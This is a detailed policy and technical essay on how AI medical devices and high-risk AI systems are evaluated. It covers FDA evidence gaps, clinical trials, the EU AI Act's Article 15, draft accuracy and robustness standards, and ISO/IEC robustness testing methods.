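*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined public FDA summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56%) and stated that no such study had been done for another 218 (24%). Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study and 12 a randomised one. Fewer than a third reported results separately for men and women.

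A public summary can leave out evidence that the FDA saw, so these figures may understate what manufacturers submitted. But they show what a hospital can find out before it buys. Missing clinical data also matters more for some devices than others. Software that makes a scan less grainy may need only technical tests, but a tool that doctors use to decide whom to treat needs clinical data too.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) checked 950 authorised devices against FDA recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of them came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

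Chen takes a recall analysis with the same finding as proof that clinical validation is necessary for patient safety, but such a study cannot prove that. Lee and colleagues observed an association, and they also found that publicly traded companies made about half the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Large companies sell to more hospitals, so faults in their devices are more likely to be noticed, and they may also rely more on predicates instead of new studies. Either could explain part of the association. The early recalls are still worrying, because a trial in a few clinics might have caught faults that show up within months.

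### Trials that followed patients

Randomised trials of AI tools are rare, but several have tested whether patients benefit. The results vary.

The clearest effect on survival comes from a trial in Taiwan, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024), which randomised 15,965 hospital patients. A model analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In one group, it also sent doctors a warning about patients if it rated their risk of dying as high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. The benefit was mainly among patients the model had rated high-risk, the group an alert could plausibly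 help.

Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in a breast screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI tool scored each mammogram, and only the highest-risk ones went to two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening and 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit.

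*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Getting similar results with far less reading is a real benefit to a hospital short of radiologists, though the women screened would not notice it.

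*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan et al., 2023) reports less encouraging results from a trial in Spain, which randomised 3,213 people to a colonoscopy with or without a tool that highlights possible growths. Doctors using the tool found more very small growths, but they found advanced growths, which matter most for preventing cancer, in 34.8% of patients, compared with 34.6% without the tool. Counting all the growths found would have overstated the tool's benefit.

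### When the trial is slower than the software

Developers object that outcome trials take too long. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A hospital that buys the tool now may well get a later version than the researchers tested.

Rare outcomes make this worse. Showing that the drop from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 was real would take a trial with more than half a million women in each group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Developers are unlikely to run a trial that large for each new version.

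Section 860.7 seems to assume that a device stays the same, because it requires a well-controlled investigation to use a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 860.7* (2012) dates the section to 1978, when most devices could easily meet this condition. A developer that retrains its tool every month would have to pause the retraining during the trial, or the researchers would be testing several devices in the same trial.

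The regulation allows evidence of effectiveness other than controlled trials. For devices that need premarket approval, the statute also requires the FDA to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the data needed before approval. IMDRF encourages manufacturers to use software's connectivity to monitor performance and improve their products. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) includes monitoring and real-world performance evaluation among the life cycle steps.

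The FDA goes further for generative AI in its August 2026 discussion paper. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Developers would run standard tests, then confirm the results clinically. One option is shadow deployment, in which a tool usually processes real cases without affecting care. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds no sign of a separate evidentiary standard for these devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not guidance and sets no policy.

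A pilot programme called TEMPO already takes a similar approach. MedTech Dive reports that the programme lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such an exchange before but has been reluctant to adopt it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

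The regulators' reply deals with changing software better than it deals with benefit. Monitoring can show that a tool has become less accurate, at least if somebody checks a sample of the cases it did not flag, but it cannot by itself show whether patients are better off than they would have been without the tool. If the retinal tool's clinics send 72 patients for treatment in a year, the developer still needs to know how many would have gone anyway. A health service could find out by switching the tool on in a random half of its clinics first and comparing the two halves. Some outcome trials can also be short. The electrocardiogram trial followed each patient for only 90 days, which was feasible because deaths are common among hospital patients.

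### Effectiveness in a management system

Companies that sell AI also use "effective" in a sense unrelated to patients. ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management, defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results.

The retinal tool's developer might plan to train staff at 50 clinics, answer every complaint within two days and release four updates a year. If it does all this, its management system is effective in the ISO 9000 sense, even if no patient's sight improves. A company that misses every deadline could still sell a tool that saves people's sight.

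The FDA's test for effectiveness requires clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Under ISO 9000's definition, the company chooses which results count, and these can include better outcomes for patients but don't have to.

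## Accuracy and robustness as legal requirements in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness before providers can sell them in the EU. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will be able to fine a provider that falls short up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

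Legislators kept the duty general on purpose. A document from the European Ombudsman traces this method to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which EU product laws contain only essential requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical details. There is a strong case for using it with AI, because a single article has to cover tools that sort chest scans, mark exams and screen job applicants. A legal minimum of 90% sensitivity would be meaningless for a tool that marks exams, and in a few years it might be too low for one that sorts scans. Parliament can require a system to work well enough for its purpose and hold the provider responsible. Engineers can then revise the test methods as the technology changes, without new legislation.

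### Which systems the duty covers

The duty in Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, conclude that software for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. The chest-scan tool probably would too.

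*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly to narrow the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. In a lift, software that detects a hand trapped in the doors has a safety function, but software that shortens waiting times does not. A component also qualifies as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people. The waiting-time software would therefore qualify if a fault in it could move the lift with its doors open.

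The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act. Article 15, for example, will not apply directly to a driverless forklift. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the legal text, which has five short paragraphs.

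Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. These two criteria can conflict. For example, if the best available tool finds 60% of a rare type of tumour, a tool that matches it has reached the state of the art but still misses too many tumours to replace a radiologist. The provider could instead sell it as a second reader alongside a radiologist, which would change its purpose and therefore the appropriate level.

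The consistency requirement still applies after a system is sold. If the scan tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% over three years because hospitals buy new scanners, the provider may be in breach even though the software has not changed.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 draws a comparison with EU law on measuring instruments. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a reference weight, but the nearest equivalent for the scan tool is a set of radiologists' labels, some of which are wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing the benchmarks.

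Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act extends this duty to robustness and cybersecurity. A hospital will therefore get figures, but the provider's reasons for choosing those metrics go in the technical documentation, which is for authorities and assessors. The scan tool's provider could truthfully declare only overall accuracy, which reveals little about how many urgent scans the tool misses. Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but a recital creates no duty of its own.

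Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. Providers may use redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Read literally, "as possible" demands more than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, since a provider can nearly always add another backup server. The paragraph also leaves unclear whether a new type of scanner counts as an inconsistency in the environment, which is part of a wider dispute about how to specify robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that researchers had paid them little attention.

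The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the scan tool learns from a hospital's confirmed diagnoses. Radiologists read flagged scans first and most carefully, so they confirm more disease there. They are more likely to overlook a small collapsed lung on an unflagged scan, and the tool then learns from the hospital's records that such scans are normal. Providers have to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The scheme in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, is stricter and allows continued learning only in AI that cannot affect the safety function.

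Paragraph 5 covers attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial examples, as well as attacks on confidentiality. It requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". If a fraudster smudges a camera lens, paragraph 5 applies, but if dirt leaves an identical smudge, paragraph 4 applies. A system that satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, though providers must show accuracy and robustness separately.

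### Whether "performance" includes effectiveness

The Act's roughly 70 definitions, listed in their amended form on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, do not include accuracy, robustness, reliability or effectiveness. The Act does define *performance*, as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". This is different from what software engineers mean by the word, and not quite what AI engineers mean either.

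The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements all determine the *intended purpose*. A provider therefore cannot describe the scan tool in the manual as a way to reorder a reading list while its sales staff tell hospitals that they can send unflagged patients home.

Article 15 contains no separate requirement of effectiveness. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which arguably covers effectiveness if the provider words that purpose as a benefit to patients. If a retinal tool's stated purpose is only "to detect signs of diabetic damage in photographs", the tool can achieve it even when half the flagged patients never see a specialist. An authority would have better grounds to ask for evidence of benefit if the provider's brochure promised to prevent blindness.

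Even if the intended purpose is read generously, performance as the Act defines it does not fully capture practical benefit. The definition refers to an ability, and a system can have an ability that benefits nobody in practice. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not of performance as such. It refers to performance metrics as ways of measuring what it requires.

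Article 15 does not clearly require providers to check whether using their system changes outcomes. This matters less for medical devices, because EU medical device law separately requires clinical evidence. It matters more for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring. For example, a tool might accurately predict which job applicants will get good ratings from their managers after a year, yet leave the employer with the same staff as before because it picks people the employer would have hired anyway.

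### What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. Two years later, it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three of its ten separate subjects.

The Act does not define accuracy, but the request defines it as the system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it. The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. If 1% of scans should be flagged, a tool that flags none has a statistical accuracy of 99%, but it has no accuracy in the Commission's sense because it cannot perform its task. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that this meaning is close to what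 ISO/IEC call functional correctness.

Under the request, the accuracy standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, it must also set metrics for particular kinds of system and suitable levels to measure accuracy against. A standards committee could therefore set minimum accuracy levels for some uses if its members agreed on them.

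On robustness, the Commission's request specifically requires only that the standard cover every element of Article 15(4). The Act does not define "robustness", so the drafters have to find their own definition. The Commission wants them to use one common set of terms and to build on international terminology where it fits the Act. ISO/IEC documents offer both "any circumstances" and "a variety of circumstances", so the choice between them is still open. The request also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over different ones in a standard. That helps with "intended purpose", but for "robustness" the only limit is that a standard's definition must not contradict the Act's intent or objectives.

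### What a presumption of conformity does

Under Article 40, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, a cited harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. If a robustness standard covered hardware faults but not feedback loops, a provider that followed it would still have to prove by other means that it had dealt with feedback loops.

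The European Commission explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, an authority may suspect that a sensitivity of 70% on older scanners is too low. If the provider has followed a cited accuracy standard, the authority has to show that 70% is not appropriate. Otherwise, the provider has to show that it is.

The presumption also helps honest providers. A small company cannot easily guess what 27 national authorities will accept, but with a standard it knows what to measure and document before it spends money on testing. If the standards bodies do not deliver one, the European Commission can write common specifications itself, under conditions set out on its *Article 41* page.

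### From one draft to two

The detail on accuracy and robustness is to come from prEN 18229, a draft European standard in several parts. In January 2026 the work programme still had both subjects in a single Part 2, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe as being drafted. The committee has since split them into Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. DIN, Germany's national standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for both, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 4 and its entry for Part 5.

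The separation follows the Commission's list and would allow the Commission to cite one part before the other. A provider could then rely on the presumption of conformity for accuracy while still having to prove robustness by its own means. The boundary between the parts will need care, because a tester could record the same result under either heading, such as a drop in the scan tool's sensitivity from 90% to 70% on a second type of scanner.

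According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, Part 4 provides terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for chest scans.

The work is very late. The Commission's renewed request gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. The projects for Parts 4 and 5 began eleven months after that deadline, and neither part is finished. The request expires in February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

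| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | Commission first requests AI standards |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 31 August 2025 | Deadline in the renewed request |
| 4 August 2026 | Separate projects for accuracy and robustness begin |
| 28 February 2027 | Renewed request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 starts to apply to high-risk products and safety components under Annex I |
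| 2 August 2030 | Older systems for public authorities must comply |

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and a year later to products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed both dates because, according to its preamble, standards were late and national authorities were set up late. This weakens the claim that standards let the rules keep up with technology without new legislation, since legislators had to pass a new law when the standards were not ready. They did not, however, have to change Article 15's general wording.

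Under the regulation, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives a provider that discovers a weakness in an old model a reason not to redesign it, since a significant change would trigger all the duties at once. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may still force a repair. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit parts of Article 15 in those cases.

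### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four decisions a provider has to make before it can declare an accuracy level under Article 15: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each combines a technical method with a judgement about which errors matter. Their running example is melanoma detection. The figures below are invented.

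The choice of *metric* reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless referral as equally bad, but a provider could give the missed melanoma more weight. Suppose that among 10,000 moles, tool A misses 10 melanomas and causes 400 needless referrals, while tool B misses 4 and causes 900. If one miss is as bad as 50 needless referrals, tool A has the better score, with 900 penalty points against 1,100. If one miss is as bad as 100 needless referrals, tool B has the better score on the same data, with 1,300 points against 1,400. Some ethicists would reject the calculation altogether, because it assumes that one can trade a patient's death against the clinic's time.

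Providers often balance several metrics by combining them into a single score, which can hide important differences. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 30% precision has an F1 score of 45%, and so does a tool with 30% sensitivity and 90% precision. Among 100 patients with melanoma, the first tool finds 90 and the second finds 30. Reporting the metrics separately shows this difference, but the provider still has to decide the minimum acceptable value for each.

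*Measurement* depends on the test data. Developers try to make a test set resemble future patients in sex, age, skin type and diagnosis. Two sexes, five age bands, five skin types and two diagnoses make 100 combinations, so a set of 2,000 photographs has an average of 20 for each. Since melanoma is rare, some combinations may have no photographs. Developers can match each property separately, but a set with the right share of women and the right share of dark-skinned patients may still contain hardly any dark-skinned women. When a patient has several photographs, keeping them all in either the training data or the test data gives a better estimate for new patients, but makes it harder to balance properties of the photographs, such as the camera.

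Developers can estimate the uncertainty in a test score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test set and measuring how much the score varies. Bootstrapping cannot reveal a failure in a group that is missing from the test set.

The threshold depends on what the tool replaces. If it takes over yearly check-ups from dermatologists, it should probably do better than they do. If it is an extra check for people who would otherwise only see a family doctor, a lower threshold may be enough. A comparison with people also means choosing between the average dermatologist and the best one. For a tool that does something new, there may be nobody to compare it with.

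The Act requires providers to document part of this reasoning by justifying their metrics and reporting accuracy both overall and for particular groups. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find no explicit duty to report different metrics separately, and they expect the standards to regulate the procedure while leaving the choices to providers. That seems right, given the scope of Part 4. A good procedure still has some value, because an authority can challenge a weight of 50 if the provider has written it down.

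### The same accuracy for different people

Even if a provider makes all these choices carefully, the accuracy figure it declares may not reveal that some individuals' results are arbitrary. Suppose a public agency uses a model to decide which of 1,000 benefit claims to investigate. The developer trains the model twice on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. Each version is right about 900 claims. If 40 of each version's 100 errors are on the same claims, each makes 60 errors that the other does not, so the two versions disagree about 120 claims. Whether the agency investigates those claims depends on which version it installed.

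Machine-learning researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Both versions have a declared accuracy of 90%, and their accuracy for men, women or any other group could also be the same. The requirement to perform consistently probably does not help the 120 people, because it concerns the level of accuracy, which stays the same.

Human officials also disagree with one another, so some arbitrariness is unavoidable. But an official can at least give a claimant a reason for the decision, which a different random number does not provide. A provider could measure this arbitrariness by training several versions of the system and counting the claims on which their outputs differ. The agency could then send those claims to an official. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a related tool, conformal prediction, which attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction and could also help identify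 doubtful cases. Article 15 does not expressly require any of this, although a standard could.

### Who should settle the value questions

Some critics think that standards committees will decide too much. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, discusses prEN 18283, a draft standard on bias that opened for public comment in October 2026. She argues that once such standards are in force, their interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. The people who write them are not elected. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have the opposite worry, that standards bodies avoid hard value questions and leave them to companies. Both can happen at once, because a committee can decide which measures of fairness are acceptable and a company can then pick the one that suits it.

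Napolitano also describes how public bodies have dealt with such a question. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm for showing job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both acted after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. Unlike a standards committee, these bodies have a public mandate to judge discrimination. But they ruled after Facebook had shown the advertisements, whereas a standard is supposed to prevent the harm.

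Defenders of the standards route can point to several controls. According to the European Commission, its officials observe the committee's meetings, and it reviews the substance of each finished standard before citing it. Experts from companies, universities and civil society can join through their national standards bodies. The Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every three months, including on how small companies and societal groups took part. The Commission also cites a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Standards are also voluntary, so a provider that disagrees with one can prove compliance another way.

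These controls work better for technical mistakes than for value judgements. A reviewer can easily notice that a draft leaves out feedback loops. But if a draft lets a provider justify 70% sensitivity by the cost of doing better, the reviewer has little to judge it against except the word "appropriate". Open membership also favours those who can afford to take part. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed initiative, has given more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each. That helps a patients' group send someone to a few meetings, but a manufacturer can pay an engineer to attend for years. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency at this drafting stage, when outsiders can still influence the text.

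Putting every threshold into legislation would be worse. Members of Parliament know no more about melanoma tools than a committee does, and they would have to amend the law whenever the tools improved. It would be better for the committees to decide how to measure performance, including how to split test data and calculate uncertainty, and for a public body to set minimum levels for the few uses where errors do the most damage. The Commission could do some of this through common specifications, though it would need many of the same experts.

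If nobody sets the required levels of accuracy and robustness in advance, an authority or a court will eventually have to set them in a dispute over a particular product. A provider that has followed a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal will then be presumed to comply with the Act, and the authority will have to prove that the product falls below a level that no public body has defined.

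## Which disturbances a system must withstand and how much it may degrade

A robustness standard can either use a single definition for every kind of AI system and let each provider choose its own tests, or name the disturbances that systems in each sector must withstand, such as a new type of scanner or a blurred photograph. In the second case, it also limits how much a system's performance may degrade under each disturbance.

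A general standard is easier to maintain and covers products that have no sector standard. A company that sells to both hospitals and banks also has to learn only one procedure. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the JRC prefers general standards, with sector-specific requirements only where strictly necessary. The JRC also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for robustness requirements to be both general and this prescriptive.

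### Four blanks in the definition

Their argument builds on a philosophical analysis by Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*. A claim that a system is robust, on this account, has four blanks. The *target* is whatever has to stay stable, and the *modifier* is whatever changes. The *domain* is the range of changes that count, which is not the same as a system's domain of use. The *tolerance* is how much the target may move. Freiesleben and Grote write the condition roughly as follows:

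d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α, for every m in D

For the chest-scan tool, the target T could be sensitivity. M would be the type of scanner, and D a list of three types. The function d would measure the change in sensitivity, and α would limit that change to 5 percentage points. The tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% on a second type of scanner, so it fails if that type is on the list. If the list contains only the first type, the tool passes because the scanner type never changes.

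The "do" in the formula comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets the scanner type rather than just observing which scanner produced each scan. Suppose the hospital with the second scanner also treats sicker patients, whose scans are harder to read. Comparing the two hospitals would then mix the effect of the scanner with the effect of the patients. To separate them, a tester needs scans from both machines of the same patients or very similar ones.

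Tamponi and colleagues reduce the scheme to two questions that a provider can answer in practice: "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The answer to the first depends on which errors matter. For example, a filter that selects safe videos for children should keep its precision, even if it rejects some harmless videos. The answer to the second depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

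Their main evidence is a comparison of two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured the area under the ROC curve before and after the disturbance, but neither result would be much help in judging the other system.

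This comparison proves less than Tamponi and colleagues suggest. It shows that two groups of researchers chose different tests, which doesn't mean the two systems need different ones. A kidney cancer classifier will also be used on patients from new hospitals, and a fraudster can alter an X-ray as easily as a slide. Both systems also detect disease in medical images, so even a sector standard for medical imaging would have to choose between the tests or require both.

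### What ISO/IEC already concede

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness testing for neural networks. Part 1, an overview from 2021, sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. In December 2023 CEN/CENELEC adopted Part 1 as a European technical report. The report contains no requirements, although Tamponi and colleagues at one point call it a harmonised standard.

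ISO/IEC partly agree with the critics. Part 1 describes the evaluation of robustness as "case-specific" and gives robustness to inputs unlike those in the training data as an example of a goal that is too vague. A network could meet that goal completely or not at all, depending on the inputs. The remaining dispute is therefore about who should specify the disturbances a system must withstand and how much it may degrade.

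Part 1 gives evaluators much freedom here. They state a goal, plan and run the tests, and then decide whether the system has met the goal. If it hasn't, they go back to an earlier step and may add goals or modify the metrics. That is sensible when the first metric was a bad choice, but a developer could keep changing the metric until the system passes.

### What a formal proof covers

Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), deals with formal methods. The property that researchers most often try to prove is that a small change to an input never changes the output. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, state the condition in its usual form:

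F(x′) = F(x), for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original scan, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is an altered version. F is the label the network gives, such as "urgent". The distance between the two scans is ‖x′ − x‖, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the proof covers. The condition must hold for *every* altered scan within that distance.

Researchers measure the distance in several ways, such as by the largest change to any single pixel. If a greyscale scan has pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and ε is 0.01, a proof covers every version of the scan in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.01, including the one an attacker would pick.

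A formal method can return a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Suppose the scan tool labels 950 of 1,000 scans correctly. A verifier proves that 700 of those labels are stable, and an attack program finds counterexamples for another 150. The remaining 100 correct labels are unresolved. Researchers call the proven share of all scans, here 70%, *certified robust accuracy*. The true share is between 70% and 80%, so these results cannot establish whether the tool meets a standard that requires 75%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats narrowing such an interval as the aim of verification.

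The proof is also what ISO/IEC call *local*, meaning that a proof about one patient's scan does not extend to the next patient's. It also does not establish that the label is right. If the tool wrongly labels a scan "not urgent", a verifier may still prove that the label would stay the same under every pixel change the proof covers.

ISO/IEC contrast local properties with *global* ones, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties suit systems whose inputs have a clear meaning, such as a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, because an engineer can specify which distances and speeds to expect. They are less suited to the scan tool because nobody can list which combinations of pixel values make a realistic chest scan.

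The ε condition concerns *stability*, the extent to which an output stays the same when inputs change. ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for decisions such as classification. For networks that produce a number, they suggest criteria based on *sensitivity*, which here means how much the output varies, not a doctor's sensitivity rate. A hospital might require that a 1% change in brightness never alters the measured width of a tumour by more than a millimetre. According to a note in Part 2, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when an input change is informative. This contradicts the definition above it and looks like a slip.

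### Why one distance cannot hold everywhere

A strict standard might require the ε condition to hold at every scan the tool could receive. Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that, under one further assumption, only useless systems could meet this requirement.

The argument starts with two scans, one that the tool flags as urgent and one that it doesn't. A series of realistic scans connects them, each differing from the one before by less than ε. The tool's output must be stable at the first scan, so the tool also flags the next one. The same reasoning applies at each scan in turn, so the tool must flag the last one too. But it doesn't flag that scan, which is a contradiction. A tool that meets the condition everywhere must therefore flag all the scans or none of them.

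This assumes that such a chain exists. Some tasks may not have one, because no realistic input lies near the boundary between two classes. For chest scans it seems plausible, because collapsed lungs range in size from trivial to life-threatening. A useful tool has to change its answer somewhere along that range, and close to that point a tiny change in the scan will be enough to change the answer.

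Hornischer considers two weaker conditions. The first lets the safe distance shrink near the boundary, but it is too weak because typical networks satisfy it however badly they were trained. The second requires nearby inputs to produce the same output with a probability above some threshold. Hornischer sees this as a promising start, and it is close to one of the statistical tests that ISO/IEC propose.

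### Three ways to measure degradation

Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods and is still a draft. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026. It describes three measures that lead to a verdict, and the tester must set a threshold for each before the assessment. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Measure | What the tester calculates | Example for the scan tool |
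|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference in score between expected and unexpected conditions | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% on a second scanner type, a drop of 20 points |
| Failure rate | The share of test cases in which the output breaks a stated rule | After a rotation of 2 degrees, 30 of 1,000 scans get a different label, or 3% |
| Violation probability | The estimated chance that a random disturbance breaks a stated rule | Simulated noise changes a scan's label about once in 50,000 tries |

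A tester can often measure the failure rate without knowing the right answers, which partly avoids the oracle problem. For example, a slightly rotated scan shows the same patient, so the label should stay the same, whatever it is. But measuring the performance drop requires labelled scans from both conditions, and radiologists' time is expensive.

Low violation probabilities are hard to measure by simple sampling. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random disturbances without a violation. The draft refers to techniques from reliability engineering that search for rare failures more efficiently. It notes that these statistical approaches, unlike some formal ones, give no guarantee.

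Measuring the drop in performance can miss instability. Suppose the tool gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong. After the hospital changes its image compression, the tool gets those 50 right and a different 50 wrong. The drop is zero, although the tool has changed its answer on 100 scans. Part 1 notes that neither robustness nor stability guarantees the other. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* goes further and argues that measuring robustness through accuracy lacks a theoretical justification.

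The draft's distinction between in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness also affects how to interpret a drop in performance. A system can be used outside its intended conditions even when every input is familiar. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. If the system recognises 96% of women's words and 88% of men's, its overall score falls from 92% to 89.6%, even though no recording has become harder to recognise. The remedy is to improve the system for men, and adding background noise to the training data would probably not help.

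The draft requires testers to assess each disturbance separately where possible, and then to assess "meaningful combinations". A system might process a scan correctly when it is noisy or rotated, but not when it is both. Ten disturbances make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful. A sector body that knows which faults tend to occur together could make that decision once for all providers.

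### Why a drop limit needs a minimum level

Under the draft, a system "shall be considered robust" in the respect under test if its performance drops by less than the threshold. This rule has a serious gap, which two invented systems can illustrate.

| | Normal conditions | Under the disturbance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Model B | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

If the permitted drop is 5 points, model B passes and model A fails, even though model A scores 15 points higher in normal conditions and 11 points higher under the disturbance. A hospital that bought model B because it was rated "robust" would get more wrong answers, with or without the disturbance.

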